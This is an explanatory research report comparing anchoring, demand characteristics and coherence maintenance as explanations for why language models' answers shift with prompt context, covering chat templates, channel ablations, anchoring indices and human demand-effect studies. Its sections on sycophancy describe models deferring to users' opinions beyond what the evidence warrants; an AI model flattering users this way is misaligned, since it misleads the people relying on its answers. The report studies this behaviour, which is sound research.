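# Anchoring, demand characteristics and coherence maintenance as rival explanations for context-sensitive answers in language models

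## The parts of a prompt and the three explanations

A language model's answer is context-sensitive when it changes with the text around the question, even though the question and the facts it concerns stay the same. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four commercial models an impossible task and required them to rate their own strain from 1 to 7 with each action. The ratings dropped after a model called a tool that did nothing for the task but that Szeider had described as a way to reset the system to a neutral state. Anchoring, demand characteristics and coherence maintenance are three possible explanations for the drop.

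Three explanations could account for a lower rating after the model uses the reset tool. The tool's texts contain calm terms such as "neutral" and "baseline", and the presence of these words alone may lower the rating (anchoring). The description also makes it fairly obvious what rating should follow a reset, and the model may give that rating (demand characteristics). Or the model may give a lower rating because it has just called a tool for relieving strain, and a lower rating fits that call better than an unchanged one (coherence maintenance). Each explanation places the cause in a different part of the text, so it helps to know which parts a model receives.

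### How a conversation reaches the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A chatbot user sees a series of messages, but the model receives one long string. A small program called the chat template builds this string by putting a marker before each message to name its author's role and joining everything end to end. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the result "a single flat token sequence". The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model replies by continuing from there.

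*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists four common roles: system (instructions, persona and descriptions of the available tools), user (input from outside), assistant (the model's earlier outputs, reasoning and actions) and tool (the results of tool calls). A tool is a program, such as a search engine or a calculator, that the model can run by writing a request in a fixed format.

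In its guide to the prompt format of gpt-oss, a family of models whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI prints the complete string for a short exchange about the weather in San Francisco. It contains these parts, in this order:

| Part of the string | Who writes it | What it holds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| System message | the developer, from OpenAI's template | the model's identity, the date, the level of reasoning effort |
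| Instructions | the developer | a request for a friendly tone |
| Tool descriptions | the developer | a line of explanation for each tool, for instance that it gets the current weather in a given place |
| User turn | the user | the question about San Francisco |
| Assistant turn | the model | a note that it needs the weather tool, and the call to it |
| Tool response | the program behind the tool | sunny, 20 degrees |

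The tool description and the tool response sit far apart. The description is near the top of the string from the start, whether or not the model ever calls the tool. The response appears only after a call, right before the text that the model writes next. The two are separate pieces of text, though a developer may think of the tool as one object, so an experimenter can rewrite either without changing the other.

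### The model's record of its own outputs

In an ordinary chat, this string is also the model's only record of what it wrote earlier. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, describes the service as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation history with every request. Anthropic adds that developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves. An experimenter can therefore write the model's "own" earlier answer and see how the model responds.

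Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the lack of any hidden record with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and to reply only that it is done. Several turns later, the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. Suppose an experimenter plays the game many times with random sampling switched off until the last reply, so that every run contains the same tokens up to that point. With sampling back on for the last reply, the answers can differ between runs, even though the model's state just before that reply was identical in all of them. No run therefore had its own secret number until the model wrote one down. The model may well favour 7 whenever someone asks, but that general tendency is not a memory of an earlier choice.

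Many current models write intermediate reasoning before they reply. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tells developers to drop old reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to pass it back while tool calls are in progress. Anthropic also asks developers to return reasoning blocks unchanged during tool use. In a run with tools, the model may therefore be continuing from its earlier reasoning as well as from the visible turns. An experimenter who edits only the visible turns leaves that reasoning in place. Anthropic also offers message threads, a test feature that stores the conversation on its servers for a few minutes, but this doesn't change the information available to the model.

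So only the role marker makes an assistant turn the model's own. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the internal representations of 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the representation of the assistant version was distinct from the other two. Only seven could also report, when asked, which messages were theirs. Earlier answers might still influence a model that lacks this internal distinction, but presumably only in the way the same words from anyone else would.

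### Channels, ablations and log-odds

In the rest of this report, a channel is one separable part of what the model reads: the system prompt, a tool's description, a tool's response, a user turn or the model's own earlier turn. (OpenAI uses the same word for the labels that separate a gpt-oss model's reasoning from its final reply.) A channel ablation is an experiment that neutralises or replaces the content of one channel while holding the others fixed, to see which one causes an effect. Szeider did this with the tool's description and its response.

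Moving the same words from one channel to another is a different operation, and its results are harder to interpret. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and repeated it verbatim as a user message, a tool response or a note in the system's memory. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It flagged 60 percent of the errors repeated as plain user messages and 87 percent of those in memory notes, but only 3 percent of those in tool responses. Flagging increased significantly under at least one outside role in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task.

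Channels clearly matter, but the experiment changes more than the role, because the original claim stays in the reasoning and the model also sees a separate copy of it. Chen and colleagues checked this on one model and attributed part of the increase to the boundary around the copy and part to the role label. The samples are also small, at 30 problems per combination. The measure is whether the model names the error, and models often reached the right final answer without mentioning it.

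Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, describe the general difficulty that a text's source fixes its position in the string, its role and its label all at once. They held the wording fixed, varied these features separately in 14 open-weight models, and found that position and message boundaries alone can decide which of two contradictory instructions a model follows. Among replies that followed either instruction, 72 to 95 percent followed the first when both were in one message, but only 23 to 63 percent did when they were in separate messages. An ablation that rewrites a channel in place avoids most of this difficulty because it leaves position, role and label unchanged.

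An experimenter also needs a measure that registers more than whether the answer flipped. For a yes/no question a good choice is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other:

$$\text{log-odds} = \log \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})}$$

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each answer before it writes one. A value of zero means the two answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms, 90 percent for Yes against 10 percent for No gives about 2.2. A move from 98 to 99 percent is about as large on this scale as a move from 50 to 67 percent, so the measure still shows effects on nearly certain answers. It requires access to the model's probabilities. Szeider used numerical ratings instead.

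### The three explanations

Anchoring is a shift of an answer toward a value or word in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant. The idea comes from the study of human judgment. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traces it to Tversky and Kahneman, who described in 1974 how an arbitrary first value pulls later estimates toward itself. One of the two kinds of task in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses a number that is demonstrably irrelevant. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how numerical anchors affect the output probabilities of six open-source models. The shifts mostly went toward the anchor, but their size varied greatly between models. When particular words cause the shift, the effect is lexical priming, the non-numerical counterpart of anchoring. "Baseline" would be such a word in Szeider's experiment.

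Demand characteristics are cues that let subjects infer a study's expected result and that shift their answers toward it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) credits the term to Orne, a psychologist, in 1962. For a language model, the name of an experiment may be enough of a cue. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) includes a version of Asch's conformity experiment, in which a subject judges the length of lines after a unanimous group has given a wrong answer. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, no model followed the group at a rate distinguishable from zero. When the name was added, gpt-oss-120B began to conform, and in its conforming replies it stated the correct answer before giving the group's wrong one. Two Llama models still ignored the group.

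Coherence maintenance is a model's tendency to make later outputs fit its own earlier answers or actions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, wrote either Yes or No into the assistant turn as the answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. The two versions of the conversation differed only in that one token, which shifted the log-odds of the second answer even though the conversation contained no request for consistency.

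A planted Yes is also a word in the prompt, so lexical priming might produce some of the same shift. Evidence that a model treats its own answer differently from another's would support the coherence explanation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports such a difference. A model that could see its own earlier answer tended to stick with it, but this tendency largely vanished when the prompt attributed the same answer to another model of similar size.

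### When the shift is reasonable

Under all three explanations, the question did not warrant the shift in the answer. Any test must exclude a fourth possibility, evidential use of context, in which the shift is reasonable because the prompt contains information relevant to the question. For example, if a model would ordinarily answer that a museum closes at six, but the prompt includes a notice that it closes at five today, the model should answer five, and that change is not a bias.

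Harder cases arise when the information is weak. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, point out that a user's opinion is itself a piece of evidence, so a model that moves toward it may be updating rationally and not flattering the user. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how new evidence should change a probability, gives a yardstick here, and it takes a simple form in log-odds:

$$\text{new log-odds} = \text{old log-odds} + \log \frac{p(\text{evidence} \mid \text{Yes})}{p(\text{evidence} \mid \text{No})}$$

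A source that is right on 80 percent of yes/no questions, whichever answer is correct, is four times as likely to answer Yes when the correct answer is Yes as when it is No. Its answer therefore justifies a log-odds shift of log 4, or about 1.4, wherever the model started. If the model shifts by 3, the excess needs another explanation. Atwell and colleagues make a similar comparison using probabilities they elicit from the model. They also attribute the same opinion to a third party in one condition and to the user in another, to see how much of the shift depends on who holds it.

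Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a shift in a model's answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the final answer is correct. Good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and a baseless assertion sometimes turns out to be true. In their tests, four frontier models adopted a false claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose, which is roughly what one would want from a reader who cannot check the claim.

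Szeider's tool raises this problem too. The tool changed nothing about the task, but the models had to rate their own strain, and the claim that the tool resets their processing state is relevant to that rating. It would not be absurd for a model to lower its rating because of that claim.

### Why the cause matters

Each explanation calls for a different fix. If an anchor moves the answer, researchers can remove the number or word, or vary it across many prompts so that its effect averages out. To guard against demand characteristics, they can hide the study's purpose. *Can Humans Detect AI?* does this with human volunteers, who hear a true but broader description of the study and say afterwards what they thought it was about. To prevent coherence maintenance, researchers can ask each question in a fresh context, without the model's earlier answers.

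The wrong repair may accomplish nothing. Starting a fresh context does not help against a leading tool description, because the same description is inserted again at the top. Deleting a number does not make the purpose of the study any less visible. When the model is using the context as evidence, a repair can also do harm. Shapira and colleagues found that simple measures against deference to users also made models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 seemed less deferential than Claude Sonnet 5, since it took up a user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, against 78 percent for Sonnet 5. But it took up a reliable source's suggestion only 27 percent of the time, against 98 percent for Sonnet 5, and half of the suggestions in that comparison were correct.

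A successful repair also doesn't show that there was only one cause. Szeider notes that the three mechanisms are not mutually exclusive. One tool description could easily trigger all three, because it can contain a priming word, hint at the expected rating, and prompt a tool call that later ratings then have to fit.

None of the three explanations implies that a model has feelings or intentions. "Self-report" here means a model's statement or rating about its own state, treated only as output; Szeider likewise uses the term "strictly in a behavioral sense". Demand characteristics in a human subject involve a guess about what the experimenter wants, but for a model the term means only that the output depends on cues from which a reader could make that guess.

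## Anchoring: answers pulled toward a value or word in the prompt

In the best-known anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65, although the number was irrelevant to the question.

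### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) proposed a measure that allows comparison between questions. Their anchoring index divides the difference between the answers by the difference between the anchors:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{estimate}_{\text{high}} - \text{estimate}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}$$

For the wheel of fortune this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, puts the typical range for people at 0.3 to 0.6.

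If an answer is a weighted average of the anchor and the estimate the person would have given anyway, the index equals the weight on the anchor, because the person's own estimate cancels out of the difference. In the wheel experiment, a weight of 0.36 and an unanchored estimate of about 34 percent reproduce both medians. This kind of averaging cannot produce an index below 0 or above 1, so values outside that range need another explanation.

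Because the index compares two anchored groups, it does not show what the answers would be without an anchor. A strong pull from the high anchor and none from the low one can give the same index as a moderate pull from both. Only a condition without an anchor can distinguish these cases.

### Four accounts of human anchoring

Psychologists still disagree about why people anchor. Each of their main accounts suggests something different about a model that predicts text.

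Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move toward a plausible answer and stop too soon. Adjustment takes a series of steps, and a model that immediately replies with a number writes none of them down. The explanation fits more naturally with a model that reasons in writing, because researchers could check its reasoning for an estimate that starts at the anchor and gradually moves away.

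Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective accessibility as an explanation for anchoring in 1997. In their account, people asked whether a share is higher or lower than 65 percent consider whether it might be 65 percent, which brings to mind facts that fit a high share. They then use those facts to make their own estimate. If something similar happens in a language model, the comparison question produces the effect, so the effect should shrink when an experimenter deletes that question but leaves the number in the prompt.

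Numeric priming requires no comparison between the number and the quantity being estimated. Wilson and colleagues (1996) had people copy out pages of numbers and found that those who had copied large ones gave higher estimates on an unrelated question, though Brewer and Chapman (2002) found this effect fragile. Numeric priming may be the most natural account for a language model, since models readily repeat tokens from their context. If it is correct, any mention of the number should be enough to shift the answer, whatever the sentence around it.

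According to Frederick and Mochon's (2012) scale distortion theory, an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their belief about the object. After people think about a small animal's weight, 1,000 pounds seems heavier to them, so they give a lower number for the weight of a giraffe. Numbers in a prompt might likewise set the typical size of the numbers a language model writes next. If so, the effect should weaken when the model must answer in a different unit.

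In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman placed a sentence about a slot machine before a multiple-choice question. The anchored version of the sentence contained a number, and the control version replaced it with a string of X's of the same token length, to separate the number's effect from that of the surrounding words. Low anchors shifted the expected answer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct down by 14 percent of the range of options, and high anchors shifted it up by 20 percent. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were only about 4 percent each way.

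Anchoring in these models therefore does not require a comparison question, which favours numeric priming over selective accessibility, at least for this effect. The anchor was also one of the nine answer options in both the anchored and control prompts, so the slot machine only added a second mention of it.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) varied the response scale. In a pilot with GPT-4o mini, irrelevant high and low anchors moved answers 3.3 percentage points apart on a scale from 0 to 100, but 0.9 points apart (after conversion to percentages) on a scale from 0 to 13. Both scale distortion and numeric priming predict this reduction, because a model cannot copy a 65 onto a scale that ends at 13. The pilot also had only four problems per condition. In a larger follow-up, smaller scales sharply reduced how often models repeated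 a number from the prompt, but made the answers less accurate. Jhang leaves open whether the models copied less or had fewer chances to produce a match.

### Which part of the prompt carries the effect

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo tried to measure directly how much one part of the prompt contributes to the answer. The study splits a prompt into four fields: a scene (a roulette wheel lands on a number), a comparative question (is the percentage larger or smaller than that number?), an absolute question (what is your best guess?) and the anchor (the number itself).

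Valencia-Clavijo measured anchoring from the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, without asking it to write one. The study computes the model's log-probability for each of the 101 answers from 0% to 100%, then rescales these so that the probabilities add up to 1. The model's expected answer is the average of the 101 answers, weighted by probability. The anchoring effect is the change in this expected answer between the low and the high anchor.

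The contribution of the anchor field is its Banzhaf value, after a measure that Banzhaf devised in 1965 for the power of a voter in a weighted vote. The idea is to add the field to every possible combination of the other fields and average the change that results:

$$\beta_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{2^{3}} \sum_{S} \left[ v(S \cup \{\text{anchor}\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Here v is the log-probability of one particular answer, such as 60%, and S runs over the eight combinations of the remaining three fields: no field, the scene alone, the comparative question alone, the absolute question alone, the three pairs, and all three. Each combination needs one prompt with the number and one without it, so 16 prompts give the exact value.

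As an invented example, suppose adding the number raises the log-probability of the answer 60% by 1.2 in the four combinations that include the comparative question and by 0.4 in the four that do not. The Banzhaf value is (4 × 1.2 + 4 × 0.4) / 8 = 0.8, so on average the number multiplies the probability of that answer by e^0.8, or about 2.2. The average does not show the interaction in this example, where the number's effect on the log-probability is three times as large when the comparative question is present.

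Valencia-Clavijo tested six small, older models on five questions about the membership of the United Nations, such as the share of South American countries. Each question appeared once with the anchors 10 and 65 and once with another pair, also 55 points apart. The table averages the ten results for each model. The anchoring index is the mean shift divided by 55. The last column counts the cases in which the anchor field's Banzhaf value, averaged over all 101 answers, was larger under the high anchor than under the low one.

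| Model | Mean shift in points | Smallest and largest shift | Anchoring index | Larger Banzhaf value under high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 | 11.6 and 35.7 | 0.44 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 | −5.9 and 53.3 | 0.41 | 7 of 10 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 | 13.2 and 29.2 | 0.39 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 3.6 and 13.4 | 0.19 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7.4 | 4.3 and 10.6 | 0.13 | 2 of 10 |
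| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 1.5 and 12.1 | 0.10 | 9 of 10 |

Of the 60 shifts, 58 went toward the anchor. Both exceptions came from Llama-2-7B, whose average obscures how differently it responded to the high and low anchors. Under the high anchor, its expected answer was always within six points of the anchor, but under the low anchor it ranged from 18 to 78 percent. The low anchor often seems to have had little effect. This pattern looks more like copying the high number than like a steady pull in both directions.

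The Banzhaf values are harder to interpret. Phi-2 had the smallest shifts, but its Banzhaf value was nearly always larger under the high anchor. GPT-Neo-125M shifted toward the anchor every time, but its Banzhaf value was usually smaller under the high anchor. These results are compatible because an anchor that makes answers near 65 more likely and answers near 10 less likely can leave the average over all 101 answers unchanged. The average mostly reflects whether the anchor makes percentages more likely in general, and barely reflects where on the scale they fall. The study's combined sensitivity score, which ranks Phi-2 second of the six models and Falcon-RW-1B fifth, has the same problem.

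The measure also weights every combination of fields equally. One combination has no other fields, so the prompt contains little more than the number and some punctuation. Only one of the eight contrasts uses the complete prompt that a user might plausibly write.

The study cannot show whether the number has more effect in the roulette wheel scene or in the comparative question. Blanking the anchor field removes the number from both places, and the study reports values only for that field. Treating the two mentions as separate fields would answer this with a modest increase in prompts, from 16 to 32 per anchor.

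### How much the set-up decides

A researcher who wants to know whether models anchor has to choose a model, a question and a way to present the number. Vaccaro ran many of the possible combinations to see how much these choices matter. The experiment crossed nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with:

- three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none)
- three distances between the anchors
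- three ways of delivering the anchor (comparative, embedded and incidental)
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers (keep or exclude them)

This gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications, each with its own anchoring index. The indices ranged from clearly negative, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Depending on the specification, a researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. They could even pick three models from different families that all happened to show the effect and present this as a robustness check.

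The spread probably overstates how much the underlying tendency varies. Each index rests on a single question, and the 2,430 results come from only 1,215 experimental conditions, because the outlier rules process the same answers in two ways. Random variation also has more effect when the anchors are close together. If two answers differ by 6 points by chance, the index is 0.1 for anchors 60 points apart but 0.6 for anchors 10 points apart. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real.

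The choice of delivery method matters most for the accounts above. A comparative anchor comes with a question that makes the model weigh it, while an incidental anchor merely appears in the text. Selective accessibility predicts a larger effect for the comparative version, and numeric priming predicts little difference. Vaccaro's discussion treats all the choices together and gives no separate result for delivery, so the 2,430 indices do not yet settle which prediction is right, but a reanalysis of the public data could.

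Anchoring can also depend on the answer format. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved in the expected direction under both anchors on 66 percent of questions when it had nine answer options, but on only 2 percent when it had two. The format made little difference for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which did so on 85 and 87 percent of questions, respectively. A study with a yes/no format could therefore miss an effect that the same model shows on a longer scale.

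### Confidence and susceptibility

One would expect anchors to work mainly on models that don't know the answer. The six models in *Anchors in the Machine* clearly didn't know what percentage of United Nations members are South American countries. The correct figure is about 6 percent, but every model gave an expected answer above 20 percent, even with an anchor of 10.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will resist an anchor. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Confidence here means how strongly a model favours its current answer over the alternatives. They summarise this result in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, written with Wiegreffe.

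Part of this relation may come from how researchers measure the shift. Owusu and Feldman measure the change in the expected answer and the total amount of probability that moves, both on the probability scale rather than in log-odds. A confident model can therefore look almost unaffected by an anchor that clearly shifts an undecided model. The confident model is still safer in practice, since its answer stays the same.

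Anchoring is also harder to test in a strong model that is confident of the answers. Jhang screened the questions before the main experiment and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of them for the test to be meaningful. A model that can recall a fact does not have to rely on a random number. Asking about an invented quantity would avoid this problem, and so, presumably, would asking a model to rate its own strain, since there is no published fact to recall. Low anchoring indices on trivia therefore give little assurance that self-reports are free of anchoring.

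### Numbers and words

An anchoring index requires numeric anchors a known distance apart, such as 2 and 6 on a strain scale from 1 to 7. The word "baseline" in the description of Szeider's reset tool has no position on such a scale, so nobody can compute an index for it. An experimenter can only compare ratings after a text with the word to ratings after a text without it.

The explanations do not apply neatly to words either. A model can copy a 2 from the prompt into its rating, but a word like "baseline" can affect the rating only through its associations, which makes lexical priming more like selective accessibility than like numeric priming. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. "Neutral" might favour a 4, because that is the middle of the scale, or a 1, because someone in a neutral state is not under strain.

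The standard evidence for lexical priming in people comes from word recognition. Meyer and Schvaneveldt found in 1971 that people recognise "doctor" as a word faster when it follows "nurse" than when it follows an unrelated word. This shows that one word makes another more available, but not that it changes people's judgments.

Some evidence suggests that particular words can shift the judgments of language models. Jhang cites work by Chadimová and colleagues (2024) on the Linda problem, in which people read a description of a politically active woman and often judge "bank teller and feminist" more probable than "bank teller", though it cannot be. Models made this error less often when the researchers replaced the trigger words with meaningless strings. However, removing the words also removes part of the description's meaning, so the result does not show that the mere presence of a word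 is enough to cause the error.

Jhang's own tests of non-numerical cues point the other way. The models judged which of two options was better for a person in an everyday decision. Some prompts labelled one option as the status quo or presented it as the preselected default, and stated that this assignment was random. Jhang could not confirm an effect of either cue, but advice from an independent adviser who had looked into the person's circumstances moved every model's judgments by more than 5 percentage points. This is roughly what we would expect if models respond to a text's meaning and source. However, the two cues may still have had an effect, and a status quo label differs from a stray word.

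So showing that a random 65 raises an estimate is not evidence that the word "baseline" lowers a strain rating. Explaining Szeider's result by lexical priming requires evidence about the effect of words, ideally from a prompt that contains the same words but makes no claim about the model's state.

### Countermeasures

Strong recent models may need less protection against anchoring than earlier ones. Jhang tested 50 factual questions, using anchors equal to the correct answer multiplied or divided by 1.5. Some prompts attributed the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator and others to a reliable reference source. Only the second attribution makes the number evidence about the answer, so comparing the two separates anchoring from the use of context as evidence. Jhang computed the anchoring index from the logarithms of the estimates and anchors to treat small and large quantities alike.

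When the anchors were random numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small indices. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.04, so its estimates under the two anchors differed by only about 3 percent. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that answered without written reasoning, more or less adopted the random number. Its index was 0.95, and its estimates differed by a factor of about 2.15 when the anchors differed by a factor of 2.25.

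Written reasoning might also reduce anchoring, but the evidence is mixed. Jhang cites Takenami and colleagues (2025), who saw less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations. However, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and according to Jhang's summary, the stronger of these models still showed anchoring when prompted to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

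The prompts in that study may have made the anchors unusually hard to resist. Lou's template calls them hints that "may or may not be relevant" and tells the model to make an educated guess from the information provided. It also writes into the assistant turn that the answer is based on that information. A model that uses the hint is partly following the prompt, so the persistence of the effect is weaker evidence of anchoring than it first appears.

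Telling newer models to ignore information can have some effect. In a separate experiment on hindsight, Jhang told models how a situation had turned out and then asked how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. Without an instruction to set the outcome aside, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher, and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its high reasoning setting, were 0.9 points higher. It is unknown whether the instruction would work equally well against a numerical anchor.

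Jhang was mainly interested in a different remedy, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one and averaging them. The idea is reasonable, since averaging several guesses from one person can improve accuracy. The method reduced the index from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b, whose estimates under the two anchors were then about 17 percent apart instead of 3. Jhang reports these two changes as descriptive results, not confirmed hypotheses. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a planned test found no reliable change in either direction.

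Five estimates from one reply are not independent, because the model conditions each one on the earlier ones. The request itself may also increase error. In follow-up experiments on probability problems, asking models to attach weights to their estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using those weights in the average, instead of counting every estimate equally, changed the same measures by less than 0.1 points.

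## Demand characteristics: answers fitted to what the prompt seems to expect

Unlike anchoring, a demand effect requires subjects to pick up on what the study is meant to show. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes failed attempts to find a task that people would refuse to do in a laboratory. His team gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions on each, took away their watches and told them to keep working. After five and a half hours the experimenter gave up. In another version, a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. The volunteers still tended to continue for hours, and afterwards explained the task as an endurance test or something similar.

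These were informal trials with three or four people per group. Orne argued that volunteers want the experiment to succeed, so they try to work out its purpose and respond in a way that supports the hypothesis. He used the term demand characteristics for all the cues that convey the hypothesis, including campus rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. He wrote that if people take the same test before and after some treatment, even the dullest student realises that the experimenter expects a change. In Szeider's experiment, the model likewise rates its strain before and after it calls the reset tool.

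### What a demand effect requires

A demand effect has three requirements. The subject must notice what the study expects, be disposed to go along with it, and be able to produce the expected result. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, put the first two into a formula. A person choosing an action *a*, such as how much money to give away, maximises

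$$U(a) = v(a) + a\,\varphi\,E[h]$$

Here *v(a)* is the value of the action to the person for ordinary reasons, and φ is the strength of the person's wish to please the experimenter. The term *h* is 1 if the experimenter wants a higher action and −1 if the experimenter wants a lower one, and *E[h]* is the person's best guess of *h*. In a simple case, *v(a)* = −(*a* − *a*₀)²/2, where *a*₀ is the action the person would take for ordinary reasons alone. The best choice is then *a*₀ + φ*E[h]*. The demand effect is the product φ*E[h]*, so it is zero if the person has no idea what the experimenter wants or doesn't care.

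Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, stress the third requirement. In most survey experiments, each participant sees only one version of the material. A participant who wanted to help the researcher would have to work out what the other group is reading and which answer would widen the gap between the groups, and could get either wrong.

If demand raises the answers in both conditions by the same amount, it cancels out of the difference between them. De Quidt and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't cancel. People would naturally give away $4 out of $10 in both versions of a game, but they guess that the experimenter hopes for generosity in one version and selfishness in the other, so they give $5 in the first and nothing in the second. The experimenter then reports a $5 difference that is due entirely to demand. Random assignment doesn't prevent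 this, because the cue comes from the treatment itself.

### Tests on human participants

One way to measure the effect of demand characteristics is to hold the treatment constant and vary only the cues. Orne and Scheibe did this in a study of sensory deprivation. Their volunteers spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, so neither group underwent sensory deprivation. One group had a red panic button, while the other had none and was told it was a control group. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, though only six of these differences were significant, at a lenient 10 percent level.

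In seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, De Quidt and colleagues used explicit cues to push answers up or down on eleven standard tasks from behavioural economics. The weak treatment told people that the researchers expected participants with these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. The strong treatment told people that they would be doing the researchers a favour by doing so. If people comply with such statements, and the statements are clearer signals than any cue hidden in the study, the undistorted answer must lie between the results of the upward and downward cues.

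Answers under the upward and downward statements differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations when the statements were weak and 0.6 when they were strong. In the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to share with another, people gave 32 percent under the weak downward statement and 38 percent under the weak upward one. Under the strong statements, they gave 25 and 43 percent. De Quidt and colleagues also had 999 people decide once without a request and once with a strong one. In the second decision, 608 moved in the requested direction and 47 in the opposite one.

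The same reasoning can be used to set lower and upper limits on the difference between two conditions. A small performance bonus raised scores on an effort task by about 541 points. With the weak statements, the limits were 530 and 588 points. With the strong statements, they widened to 177 and 949, but both were still above zero, so demand alone cannot explain the effect.

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether revealing the hypothesis makes people more likely to confirm it. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and compared treatment effects between people who had read the hypothesis and people who hadn't. In one experiment, respondents chose between news items from different outlets, and some first read that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. Revealing the hypothesis made no reliable difference. A 25-cent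 bonus for confirming it also made no reliable difference on average across the experiments, although it appeared to work in some cases.

Inattention may be one reason for the null result, as Mummolo and Peterson suggest, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to an experimenter's wishes. Without any hint, 33 percent of respondents picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. An explicit statement raised this by only 14 to 19 percentage points in the first survey, so many people failed to register or remember what they had just read. The larger response to the strong statements in the economic games also suggests that people will often comply when the request is clear and they know how to meet it.

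This inattention may not carry over to language models. A model processes the whole prompt each time it generates a token, although it may give some sentences little weight. The small effects in human surveys are therefore weak evidence that the effects in models will be small.

### How a language model could meet the same conditions

A model may recognize the expected answer because its training text is likely to include many accounts of famous studies and their results, as Joy Bose points out in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. A human volunteer who had read that much about the studies would be a poor subject. The model doesn't need this knowledge when the prompt itself makes the expected answer fairly obvious, as the description of Szeider's reset tool does.

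A model can also give the expected answer because the material is familiar, without inferring the study's purpose. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, making small changes that greatly altered the meaning. In one, they changed the reason for cutting off a local elder's beard from "to shame him" to "to shave him". The average human rating rose from −2.94, clearly immoral, to 0.48. The rating from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. The model did respond to some other changes, rating copying a classmate's notes −2.37 and copying the answer sheet −3.80. Still, when a model reproduces a textbook result on textbook material, the result could simply reflect familiar wording.

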